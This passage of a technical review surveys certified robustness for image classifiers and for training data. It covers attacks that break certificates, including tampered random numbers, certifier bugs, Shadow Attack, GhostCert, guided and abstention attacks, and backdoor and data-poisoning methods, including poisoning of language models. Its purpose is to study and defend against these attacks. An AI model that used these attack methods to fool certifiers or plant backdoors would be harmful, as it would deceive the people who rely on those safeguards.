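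Smoothing can also fail if someone tampers with the random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) considered an attacker who needs no special input or network but controls the random-number generator, perhaps through a software library or a cloud service. One attack altered a single bit of each number from the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, so that the noise was never negative. Among CIFAR-10 images that kept the same predicted class, 28% got a certified radius more than 1.5 times too large.

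The largest increase was 81-fold, but that image must have started with a radius below 0.01, because 10,000 samples with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80. Dahiya and colleagues report that the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect their attacks at the default settings. As a precedent, they cite a backdoored random number generator that the US National Security Agency promoted and that became the default in a commercial cryptography library.

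### Coding faults in a Lipschitz certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, by James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray, describes faults in the published code for GloRo networks. A GloRo network has an extra "not certified" class, whose score should be the highest that any rival of the top class could reach within the certified radius.

To find the runner-up's score, the program has to leave out the top class, but it mistakenly left out every class tied for the top score. With scores of 5, 5 and 1, it compared the 5 with the 1. When all scores were equal, no classes were left to compare, so the program certified the input at every radius, even though a tiny change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can exploit this by changing only the input. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to search for inputs whose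 scores were all zero, and for each of their three image classifiers they found inputs that the code wrongly certified.

Another fault can be exploited only by an attacker who controls the weights. The code uses power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix and its transpose, rescaling the vector to length 1 after each round. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing by it. If the weights are so small that the length is below 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector is much too short and the estimate is too low.

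To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. The network's answers stayed the same, but the code now certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

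Power iteration would be unsafe even without this bug, because it approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. Suppose a layer doubles one input and leaves the other unchanged, so it stretches a vector by a factor of at most 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997.

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches the true value from above. It replaces the weight matrix M with MᵀM, repeats this n times, and computes

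(Frobenius norm of the result)^(1/2ⁿ),

where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same layer, it gives 2.24 at n = 0, then 2.03, then 2.001. All of these are safe to use in a certificate.

Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about the billion-parameter network LipNeXt. Its training saves computation by using reduced precision to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, so whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

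### Repairs and their costs

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of leaving a safety margin, such as claiming a radius of 0.09999 after verifying 0.1. They argue that nobody has proved how large the margin must be, and that someone who designs the network can make the rounding errors as large as they like.

Outward rounding gives a proven margin. Jin and colleagues used it to compute certified radii for random linear classifiers, and their attack's success rate fell to zero. Outward rounding protects only the verifier's own calculation. To cover rounding in the network as well, the verifier must add an allowance for each operation, and these allowances build up in a deep network. Murray tested such allowances with ERAN, a public verifier, on a small CIFAR-10 network. In exact arithmetic, ERAN could prove that 41.26% of the test images were correctly classified and robust. With allowances for single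 precision, the figure dropped to 3.00%, even though Murray's setup undercounted the rounding errors. Allowances for double precision did not lower the figure. Jia and Rinard add that such allowances hold only for a particular implementation, so switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip can invalidate them.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so addition gives the same result in any order as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness. However, the designer has to round the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of the step, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks. The proof also has to suit the arithmetic. In 2021, Lin and colleagues proposed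 a version of smoothing that uses only integers, but Voráček and Hein found a step in its proof that would make certain unequal probabilities equal.

For smoothing with ordinary networks, Voráček and Hein removed the step that adds noise to the pixels, because that addition leaves a trace. Their program instead draws each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole brightness levels, using the probabilities that exact Gaussian noise followed by rounding would produce, so the theorem applies again. The certified radius for the one-line classifier is now 0.6, which no longer includes the counterexample at 0.82.

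Reusing one set of noise for every image adds almost no time, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. Generating fresh noise for each image raises the time to 31.70 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.65 to 129 seconds on ImageNet. Reusing noise is safe for a fixed test set, but in a deployed system, an attacker who learned the noise could search for inputs on which that sample is misleading. The method also assumes fair random bits, so it doesn't protect against a tampered random number generator.

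Another approach is to verify the network's actual program code with general-purpose tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 problems. In its basic setup, ESBMC solved 162 problems without a wrong answer and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but gave 121 wrong answers.

A certifier is much smaller than a network, which makes it easier to verify. Tobler and colleagues wrote one in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. It computes in exact fractions, and the proof rules out the faults they had found in the GloRo code. It certified 95.74% of MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for the original code. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.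 The proof takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. It also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray exploited that assumption by altering networks so that this same certifier issued false certificates for them.

Murray's 2026 certifier removes the assumption of exact arithmetic. Rounding can shift a network's scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running program has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds a bound E on the rounding errors, both at the original input and anywhere else in the ball. The certifier then requires

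top class's lead over each rival > L·ε + E,

where L is the constant for that lead. The table shows the share of test images that it certifies. For the last column, the certifier also ran the network in double precision to get a tighter bound on the errors.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
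| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also computed the Lipschitz bounds for CIFAR-10 in 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours. In 16-bit arithmetic it certifies nothing, because the bound on the rounding errors becomes too large. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its guarantee holds only if the hardware and software follow the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does not follow them, because it replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. Murray has extended the theory to cover that case, but Rocq has not checked the extension.

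## Threat models that do not match the attacker or the task

A certificate can have a correct proof, correct code and exact arithmetic and still cover the wrong set of changes. Ideally, this perturbation set would contain every change that preserves an image's true class, and no others. If the set is too small, an attacker can use a harmless-looking change outside it. If it is too large, it includes changes that turn one object into another, and a classifier that meets the guarantee must misclassify the new object.

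An ℓp ball can exclude imperceptible changes while including changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 length, spread over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical input, changes each number by about 0.05 on average, and the paper describes it as imperceptible. Any ℓ2 ball around the photograph that includes this noise therefore also includes the pineapple image.

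### Harmless-looking changes outside the ball

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for changes that are large in the certified norm but easy for a person to overlook. Their Shadow Attack searches for the change δ that maximizes

S(x + δ) − λ₁·C(δ) − λ₂·TV(δ) − λ₃·D(δ).

S measures how strongly the classifier favors a chosen wrong class, and the other terms are penalties that keep the change hard to notice. C grows with the average change in each color channel, TV with the differences between neighboring pixels, and D with the differences between the changes to red, green and blue. Together they produce a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that leaves the colors mostly unchanged.

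The attack is also designed to produce a large certificate. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius grows with the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the same class, so the attack averages S over 400 noisy copies and pushes as many as possible into the wrong class. The table gives the mean certified radius for unaltered images and for attacked images that the smoothed classifier got wrong.

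| Images | Noise level σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average. This is true for CIFAR-10 at every noise level, but for ImageNet only at the lowest, where the difference is just 0.01. They tried only ten wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, and trying more might have found larger radii. Even at σ = 1.00, where the means are furthest apart, the radii of attacked and unattacked images overlap too much for a minimum radius to separate them reliably.

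The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP networks, which have deterministic certificates. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, these networks certified a wrong answer for an average of about 33% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and the right answer for only 28% to 29% of unaltered images.

An attack can make a classifier certify a wrong label without contradicting the theorem behind the certificate. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A smoothed classifier certified one ImageNet photograph at an ℓ2 radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 13.28, and the classifier gave the result a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.14. Every image within 1.14 of the altered photograph gets that wrong label, as certified, but the original is far outside that ball. The two certified balls cannot overlap,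 because their labels differ, so the attacker had to move the photograph by at least 0.40 + 1.14 = 1.54, but a person may not notice a change several times that large.

Vo and colleagues' own attack, GhostCert, needs smaller changes. It finds the parts of the image that most affect the classifier's answer, uses a segmentation program to outline the objects there, and alters only the pixels inside the outlines. On the same photograph, it obtained a radius of 1.23 with a change of 4. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on about 100% of the images, while the Shadow Attack leveled off at 40%. It also fooled DensePure, a smoothed classifier with a diffusion denoiser, on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the size of the change allowed.

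Vo and colleagues' user study doesn't establish their claim that GhostCert's changes to images are imperceptible. They showed people one image from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack and asked which looked more natural. People chose GhostCert's image 58% to 74% of the time, so its changes are less conspicuous than the Shadow Attack's, but people might still notice them.

### Changes inside the ball that alter the true class

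On MNIST, some certified radii have the opposite problem of being too large. Huan Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP to train a digit classifier with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Within that limit, an attacker can fade a white stroke from a pixel value of 1 to 0.6 and paint a new stroke at 0.4 on the black background.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes inside this ball that a person would notice but that would not change the network's prediction. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples. Their program took a test digit, such as a 1, and searched for a training image of another digit, such as a 7. It rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the candidates to find a close match, then moved each pixel of the 1 toward the 7 as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the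 limit. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

People agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 digits changed by the program and for 88% of those changed by hand. The network kept the original label for 96 of the program's 100 digits, so it agreed with people on only 60% of them (the paper also gives 63%). It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

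The certified accuracy of 87% and the measured 12% are both correct, because they compare the network's answers with different labels. Certified accuracy uses the label of the original digit, while the study used the label that people gave to the altered digit. These labels agree only if the true class stays the same throughout the ball, and at a radius of 0.4 it does not.

Networks trained for robustness did worse than an undefended network on digits altered enough that people gave them a new label. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits automatically within a radius of 0.3 and had people label the results. The undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the digits that people had relabeled, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones.

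A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how robust training can lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the true class in 99% of the dataset but rarely outside it. A classifier that uses only the second number is right on 99% of the test data, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But an attacker can reverse the true class by changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5, and this classifier's answer will stay the same. A classifier that uses the first number is always right, yet its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is zero, so choosing between the two by certified accuracy at that radius would favor the wrong one.

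MNIST contains similar shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy it. Rotating and shifting the training images made such shortcuts less useful, and the networks then agreed with people more often. Those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

Balls this large are rare outside MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 16/255 could make a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print. The usual limit of 8/255 is smaller than both, and certified ℓ2 radii on ImageNet are far below the pineapple's 19. For photographs, then, balls that are too small are the more pressing problem.

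### A distance that matches human judgment

A better measure of distance would seem to solve both problems. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image x,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same true class as x and x₂ has a different one. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that never makes a mistake.

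The proof constructs a perfect classifier from any aligned distance by keeping one labeled example of each class and assigning each new image to the class of its nearest example. Under an aligned distance, the nearest example is always from the right class. The proof also constructs an aligned distance from any perfect classifier by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not.

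The definition is demanding because it requires every picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. A certificate needs only a set of allowed changes around each image, but a set that contains all the class-preserving changes and no others is just as hard to construct. A program that could test whether one image belongs to another's set would again be able to classify perfectly, by comparing each new image with one example of each class.

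The argument does not rule out partial sets, such as a very small ball, that contain many harmless changes and no harmful ones. Designers could also train a second network to judge whether two images look alike, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker could fool that network along with the classifier, so a certificate that relied on it would be unsound.

### Certificates that guide the attacker

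An attacker can use a certificate to avoid searching where no adversarial example exists. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on this idea. Each step of an ordinary gradient attack may end inside the certified ball, where it can't succeed. The new attack takes a step slightly longer than the certified radius at its current position, in the direction that most reduces the top class's lead. On the toy cat classifier, whose certificate is exact, a single step of just over 0.005 per pixel would change the answer.

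Once the attack has found a misclassified image, it uses the certificates to shrink the change from the original. The wrong answer also has a certified radius, so the attack can move the image almost that far back toward the original and the answer will stay wrong. It repeats this until the steps become negligible.

The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD) on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The sizes are median ℓ2 lengths over successful attacks.

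| Images | Guided: success | PGD: success | Guided: size | PGD: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

The guided attack found slightly smaller changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at almost the same success rate. The sizes of the changes on ImageNet are harder to compare, because the guided attack succeeded on fewer images and may have missed the difficult ones. On ImageNet it took 4.5 seconds per image instead of 51. All these changes lie outside the certified balls, so the certificates remain true.

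Cullen and colleagues advise defenders to keep certificates confidential. Defenders must also withhold the class probabilities, since anyone who knows those and σ can compute the radius. But secrecy helps only against an attacker who doesn't have the model. A white-box attacker can run the certification program privately, and under Kerckhoffs' principle defenders should expect such an attacker.

### Attacks that force the system to abstain

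Many proposed systems check each input as it arrives and decline to answer if they can't certify it. An attacker who can't change such a system's answer may still be able to make it decline. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that any defense of this kind is overcautious, even with a complete verifier.

The cat photograph has a certified radius of 0.005, so it passes a check at ε = 0.004. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.002 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3. The classifier still outputs "cat", but the certified radius falls to 0.003 and the system rejects the picture. In general, an attacker limited to ε can force a rejection unless the original image is robust at 2ε, so protecting the system's availability takes twice the radius needed to protect its answers. If another class begins within 2ε, the attacker can move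 the image halfway there, which puts the other class within ε and makes the check fail.

An attacker can also use larger changes to stop the classifier from giving an answer. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong class at σ = 0.5 with a change of length 2, the smoothed classifier abstained on 84% of the images.

An attacker can also alter the training data. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a backdoor that makes certification fail whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the input. Altered examples making up 1% of the training data lowered the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points. Tests before deployment do not reveal the backdoor because the test images lack the trigger, so a certified accuracy measured in advance gives no protection. Certifying each input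 at run time prevents false assurance, but when certification fails, the system has to rely on a fallback, such as a human operator or a slower program. That is probably less of a problem for a spam filter than for a car detecting obstacles.

### Certificates for patches and rotations

Researchers have also replaced the ball with sets closer to what a physical attacker can do. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so the matching perturbation set allows any change inside one small region, anywhere in the image. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks broke most existing patch defenses, and proposed the first certified one.

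*PatchCleanser* (2021) gives a certificate that works with any image classifier. It blanks out parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. The program classifies the image once under each mask and, if all the answers agree, returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the answer stays the same under all of these second masks, the program returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

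Suppose the classifier gives the right answer for the original image under every pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch, and mask m covers it. With m in place, the patched image is identical to the masked original, so the answer is right whatever second mask the program adds. If all the first-round answers agree, they are therefore all right. If a dissenting mask gives a wrong answer, adding m corrects it, so the program rejects the wrong answer. If the right answer is in the minority, the program returns it because it stays the same under m with every second mask. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that this reduces the problem to classifying doubly masked images accurately.

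*PatchCleanser* reports 66.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 1% of the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives 62.1% for a 2% patch, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. *PatchCensor* (2021) reports 67.1% for patches of about the same size, but its guarantee is weaker because it is a detection method and can raise an alarm instead of giving the right answer.

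A 2% patch on a 224 by 224 image is a square about 32 pixels wide. It contains 3,072 numbers, so turning the whole patch from black to white is a change of about 55 in ℓ2 norm. ImageNet certificates for ℓ2 balls rarely exceed a radius of 3, which is too small to cover that change. The proof behind *PatchCleanser* does cover patches, but it assumes that nothing changes outside the patch, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also brightens the rest of the photograph by one intensity level.

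Checking so many pairs of masks is slow. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest patch defenses typically need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model, and offers ways to trade some robustness for speed. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking. *MRCert* (2026) continues the work on patch certificates.

The masks have to be large enough to cover the patch, but Yang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches* (2024) that a real attacker will not reveal the patch's size. Attackers can also break up the patch. DorPatch, an attack by He, Ma and colleagues (2024), scatters its changes over the image and trains them to keep working when part of the image is hidden. No single mask covers all the changes, and the attack evades certified defenses.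 As with the Shadow Attack, the theorem still holds, because its perturbation set contains only patches that fit under one mask.

Rotations call for a different method because turning a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixels, even though the attacker controls only the angle. A verifier can certify a fine grid of angles and prove that the image changes by less than the certified ℓ2 radius between neighboring angles. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They also report that their system resisted adaptive attacks.

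### The dispute over ℓp certificates

Mangal and colleagues defended research on ℓp certificates in 2023, and Cullen and colleagues criticized it in a 2025 position paper. They disagree mainly about which premises a real system can rely on.

Both groups accept that a certified answer is safe from an attacker who stays within ε. Cullen and colleagues argue that outside that case, a certificate gives no information about tampering, and users can act only on a missing certificate. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert support the first claim. Abstention attacks weaken the second, because they remove certificates from inputs that the classifier still gets right.

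Certificates may still be informative about ordinary inputs. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision systems for machines such as vehicles, which found that classifiers were more accurate on inputs where they were robust. Cullen and colleagues accept that a small radius may be a sign of an attack, but only as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. The CIFAR-10 results for the Shadow Attack show how an attacker can reverse this pattern.

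Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, provided that natural images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true class does not change within ε of any natural image. They call these assumptions mild and cite measurements of the distances between images in standard datasets. Those measurements support only the first assumption. People read the digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues as different digits, even though the altered images were not in any dataset. The second assumption is much more plausible for photographs at ε = 8/255. Mangal and colleagues add that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in principle if both assumptions hold.

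On the choice of norm, Cullen and colleagues observe that an attacker can simply use another one. A certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm guarantees safety from ℓq changes only up to

min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · r,

where d is the number of input values. An ℓ2 certificate therefore keeps its full radius against ℓ1 changes, but against ℓ∞ changes it shrinks by the same factor of √d that limits randomized smoothing. Mangal and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that nobody can specify similarity in general, and that ℓp methods are the foundation for other certificates. Rotation certificates bear them out on the second point, since a method for balls of pixel changes can also handle angles. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to build more such extensions and to combine them, so the two groups recommend some of the same work.

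They disagree most sharply about users. Cullen and colleagues' worry that certificates give users a false sense of security is plausible, but they don't measure how users respond to certificates, and they call for studies of the question. They also note that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart the images in the application usually are.

Both sides describe practical use as still limited. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that companies deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples and that certified defenses "are not widely adopted". They consider smoothing and most verifiers too slow to check inputs at run time, and Lipschitz methods more promising. Cullen and colleagues describe certification projects as still at a low level of technological readiness, and recommend shared, audited code like that of OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy.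 Neither group names a deployed system that relies on these certificates. Lorenz and colleagues report that European Union guidelines and legislation have adopted the general arrangement of a model, a verifier and a fallback, but this does not show that anyone has deployed a certified classifier.

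## Guarantees about training data: poisoning and privacy

The certificates described so far protect a finished model from altered inputs. But many models learn from data that strangers supply, such as product reviews or emails marked as spam, and an attacker can often add to that data just by opening an account. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples to change what the model learns. In a privacy attack, the attacker studies the finished model to find out what was in the training data. Guarantees against both limit how much a few training examples can affect the result.

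### A certificate for filtered data

A defender can try to remove poison by discarding outliers before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage poison can do if it has to pass such a filter. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and adds poisoned examples equal to a share p of the clean ones. For any choice of model weights θ, they showed that

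test loss ≲ average loss(θ) on the clean data + p · (largest loss(θ) of any example that passes the filter).

Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the total loss at any other weights θ is at least as high. For a given θ, the attacker does the most harm by putting every poisoned example at the worst point the filter allows, and the resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss after training. The defender can therefore try many values of θ and keep the lowest bound. The worst points found along the way also form a real attack, which shows how loose the bound is.

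The bound is approximate because it assumes that the training sample represents future data well and that the filter keeps the important clean examples. It also requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck, so the bound does not cover deep networks.

On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% even with 30% poisoned data, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. On a task of classifying IMDB reviews as positive or negative, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the classification, which gives an attacker many ways to build harmful examples that pass the filter.

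These results are for a filter that uses the true average of each class and discards examples too far from it. A real defender has to compute the averages from data that may already contain poison. Suppose 100 clean examples average 0 and the filter discards anything more than 3 away from the average. If the average is fixed at 0, the filter discards any poisoned example beyond 3. If the filter computes the average from all the data, 30 poisoned examples placed at 3.9 pull it up to 0.9, and all 30 pass because they are only 3 away from it.

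The effect is much larger in many dimensions. One of the filters measures distance along the line between the two class averages, and poison can turn that line. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the filter use the poisoned averages, digit classification was still safe with up to 5% poison, but 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40%. The 7% certificate was correct, but it relied on a filter that no real defender could build. Steinhardt and colleagues recommended the method for comparing defenses at the design stage, on data known to be clean, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

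Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then attacked five filters fitted to poisoned data. The filters discarded examples that were

- far from their class average;
- far from it along the line between the two averages;
- poorly fitted by a model trained on all the data;
- outside the few directions in which most of the data vary;
- far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

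The nearest-neighbor filter fails if the attacker puts the poisoned examples close together, because each one then has near neighbors. For the other filters, the attacker picks a decoy model that fits the training data well but does badly on test data, then searches for examples that pass the filter and lead training to the decoy. With 3% poison, the error of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

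Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, all failed against the same defenses. A defender who tested only those attacks would have thought the filters worked. The designers of many defenses against adversarial examples made the same mistake. Koh and colleagues' attacker is strong because it knows the clean training data, the test set and the training method.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

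*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against poisoning without having to recognize poisoned examples. The method splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each and returns the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part based on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, one model and at most one vote.

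Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. Each inserted or deleted training example can turn at most one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 45 such changes, the two classes tie at 105 votes each. Ties go to the class listed first, so "cat" is safe against 45 insertions or deletions if it is listed before "dog", and against 44 otherwise. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the guarantee covers 22 alterations.

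The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like and does not require a clean copy of the data. If the defender's data differ from the clean data by at most 45 insertions or deletions, the clean data would have produced the same answer. The certificate also covers backdoors. If the vote on a picture containing the trigger has a large enough lead, the poison did not determine the answer.

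The proof requires that training on the same part of the data always produces the same model. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seeds. Hardware that adds numbers in a varying order could still violate this requirement.

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, and that part shrinks as models are added, so accuracy falls. But k models can never tolerate more than k/2 poisoned examples, so a guarantee against many poisoned examples requires many models. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still classified correctly with a certificate.

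| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Poison tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none |

On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each right about half the time reach 93% accuracy by voting. On CIFAR-10, the best setting tolerates 9 poisoned images out of 50,000.

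The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabeled images. Each model uses the labels in its own part of the data only for the final step. With 1,000 models, this version has 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerates 392 changed labels.

The loss of accuracy is greater on a larger dataset. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network had an accuracy of 52.5%. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three models and to 18.3% with sixteen, partly because Wang and Feizi also used smaller networks to save computation. Sixteen models can tolerate at most eight poisoned images out of 1.28 million.

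Voting can still help when there are more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to some training images and labeling them all as one class. With 32 poisoned images and a large square, the backdoor worked on 70% of test images against a single network and 23% against a vote of sixteen models. With 384 poisoned images, it worked on over 97% in both cases. With a single-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, it worked on 67% against one network and 0.35% against sixteen. Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to the absolute number of poisoned examples, since each of the sixteen models trains on only a sixteenth of them, which may be too few to learn the trigger. No theorem guarantees this extra protection, so a better-designed trigger might remove it.

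Nobody appears to have refuted the voting theorem, but it covers only a small number of poisoned examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises that number by using each part of the data to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is true, larger guarantees will have to come from more data or from models that need less of it.

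### Poisoning certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends certificates to ordinary training, to richer kinds of attack and to language models.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) applies the idea behind bound propagation to training instead of using voting. It computes bounds on the model weights that poisoned data could produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general, sound and complete method for certifying standard training. The method uses the same kind of optimization as exact verifiers for neural networks.

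Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, adapted randomized smoothing to training data. Their method trains many models on random samples of the data, with noise added to the images and labels, and averages their predictions. The defender can set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters and on how much each training image, each label and the test image may change. Earlier certificates of this type needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attacker, but this method computes the condition for certification automatically from measures of how far the attack can shift the distribution of the noisy data. The guarantee covers attackers who replace training examples, but not those who insert or delete them.

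For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies an AI agent's calls to external tools when 0.5% of the training data is poisoned. In another test, over 90% of outputs were still certified as valid against nine poisoned examples, over stretches of at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). For comparison, the paper cites earlier attacks that planted backdoors by corrupting as little as 0.01% of the data. The paper's certificates were much stronger for models fine-tuned on example answers than for those trained on human preferences. Fine-tuning only part of the model made the method faster but weakened the guarantee.

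Certificates can also underestimate robustness. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that systems that learn from recorded behavior performed well above the certified minimum under the attacks it tested.

### Differential privacy

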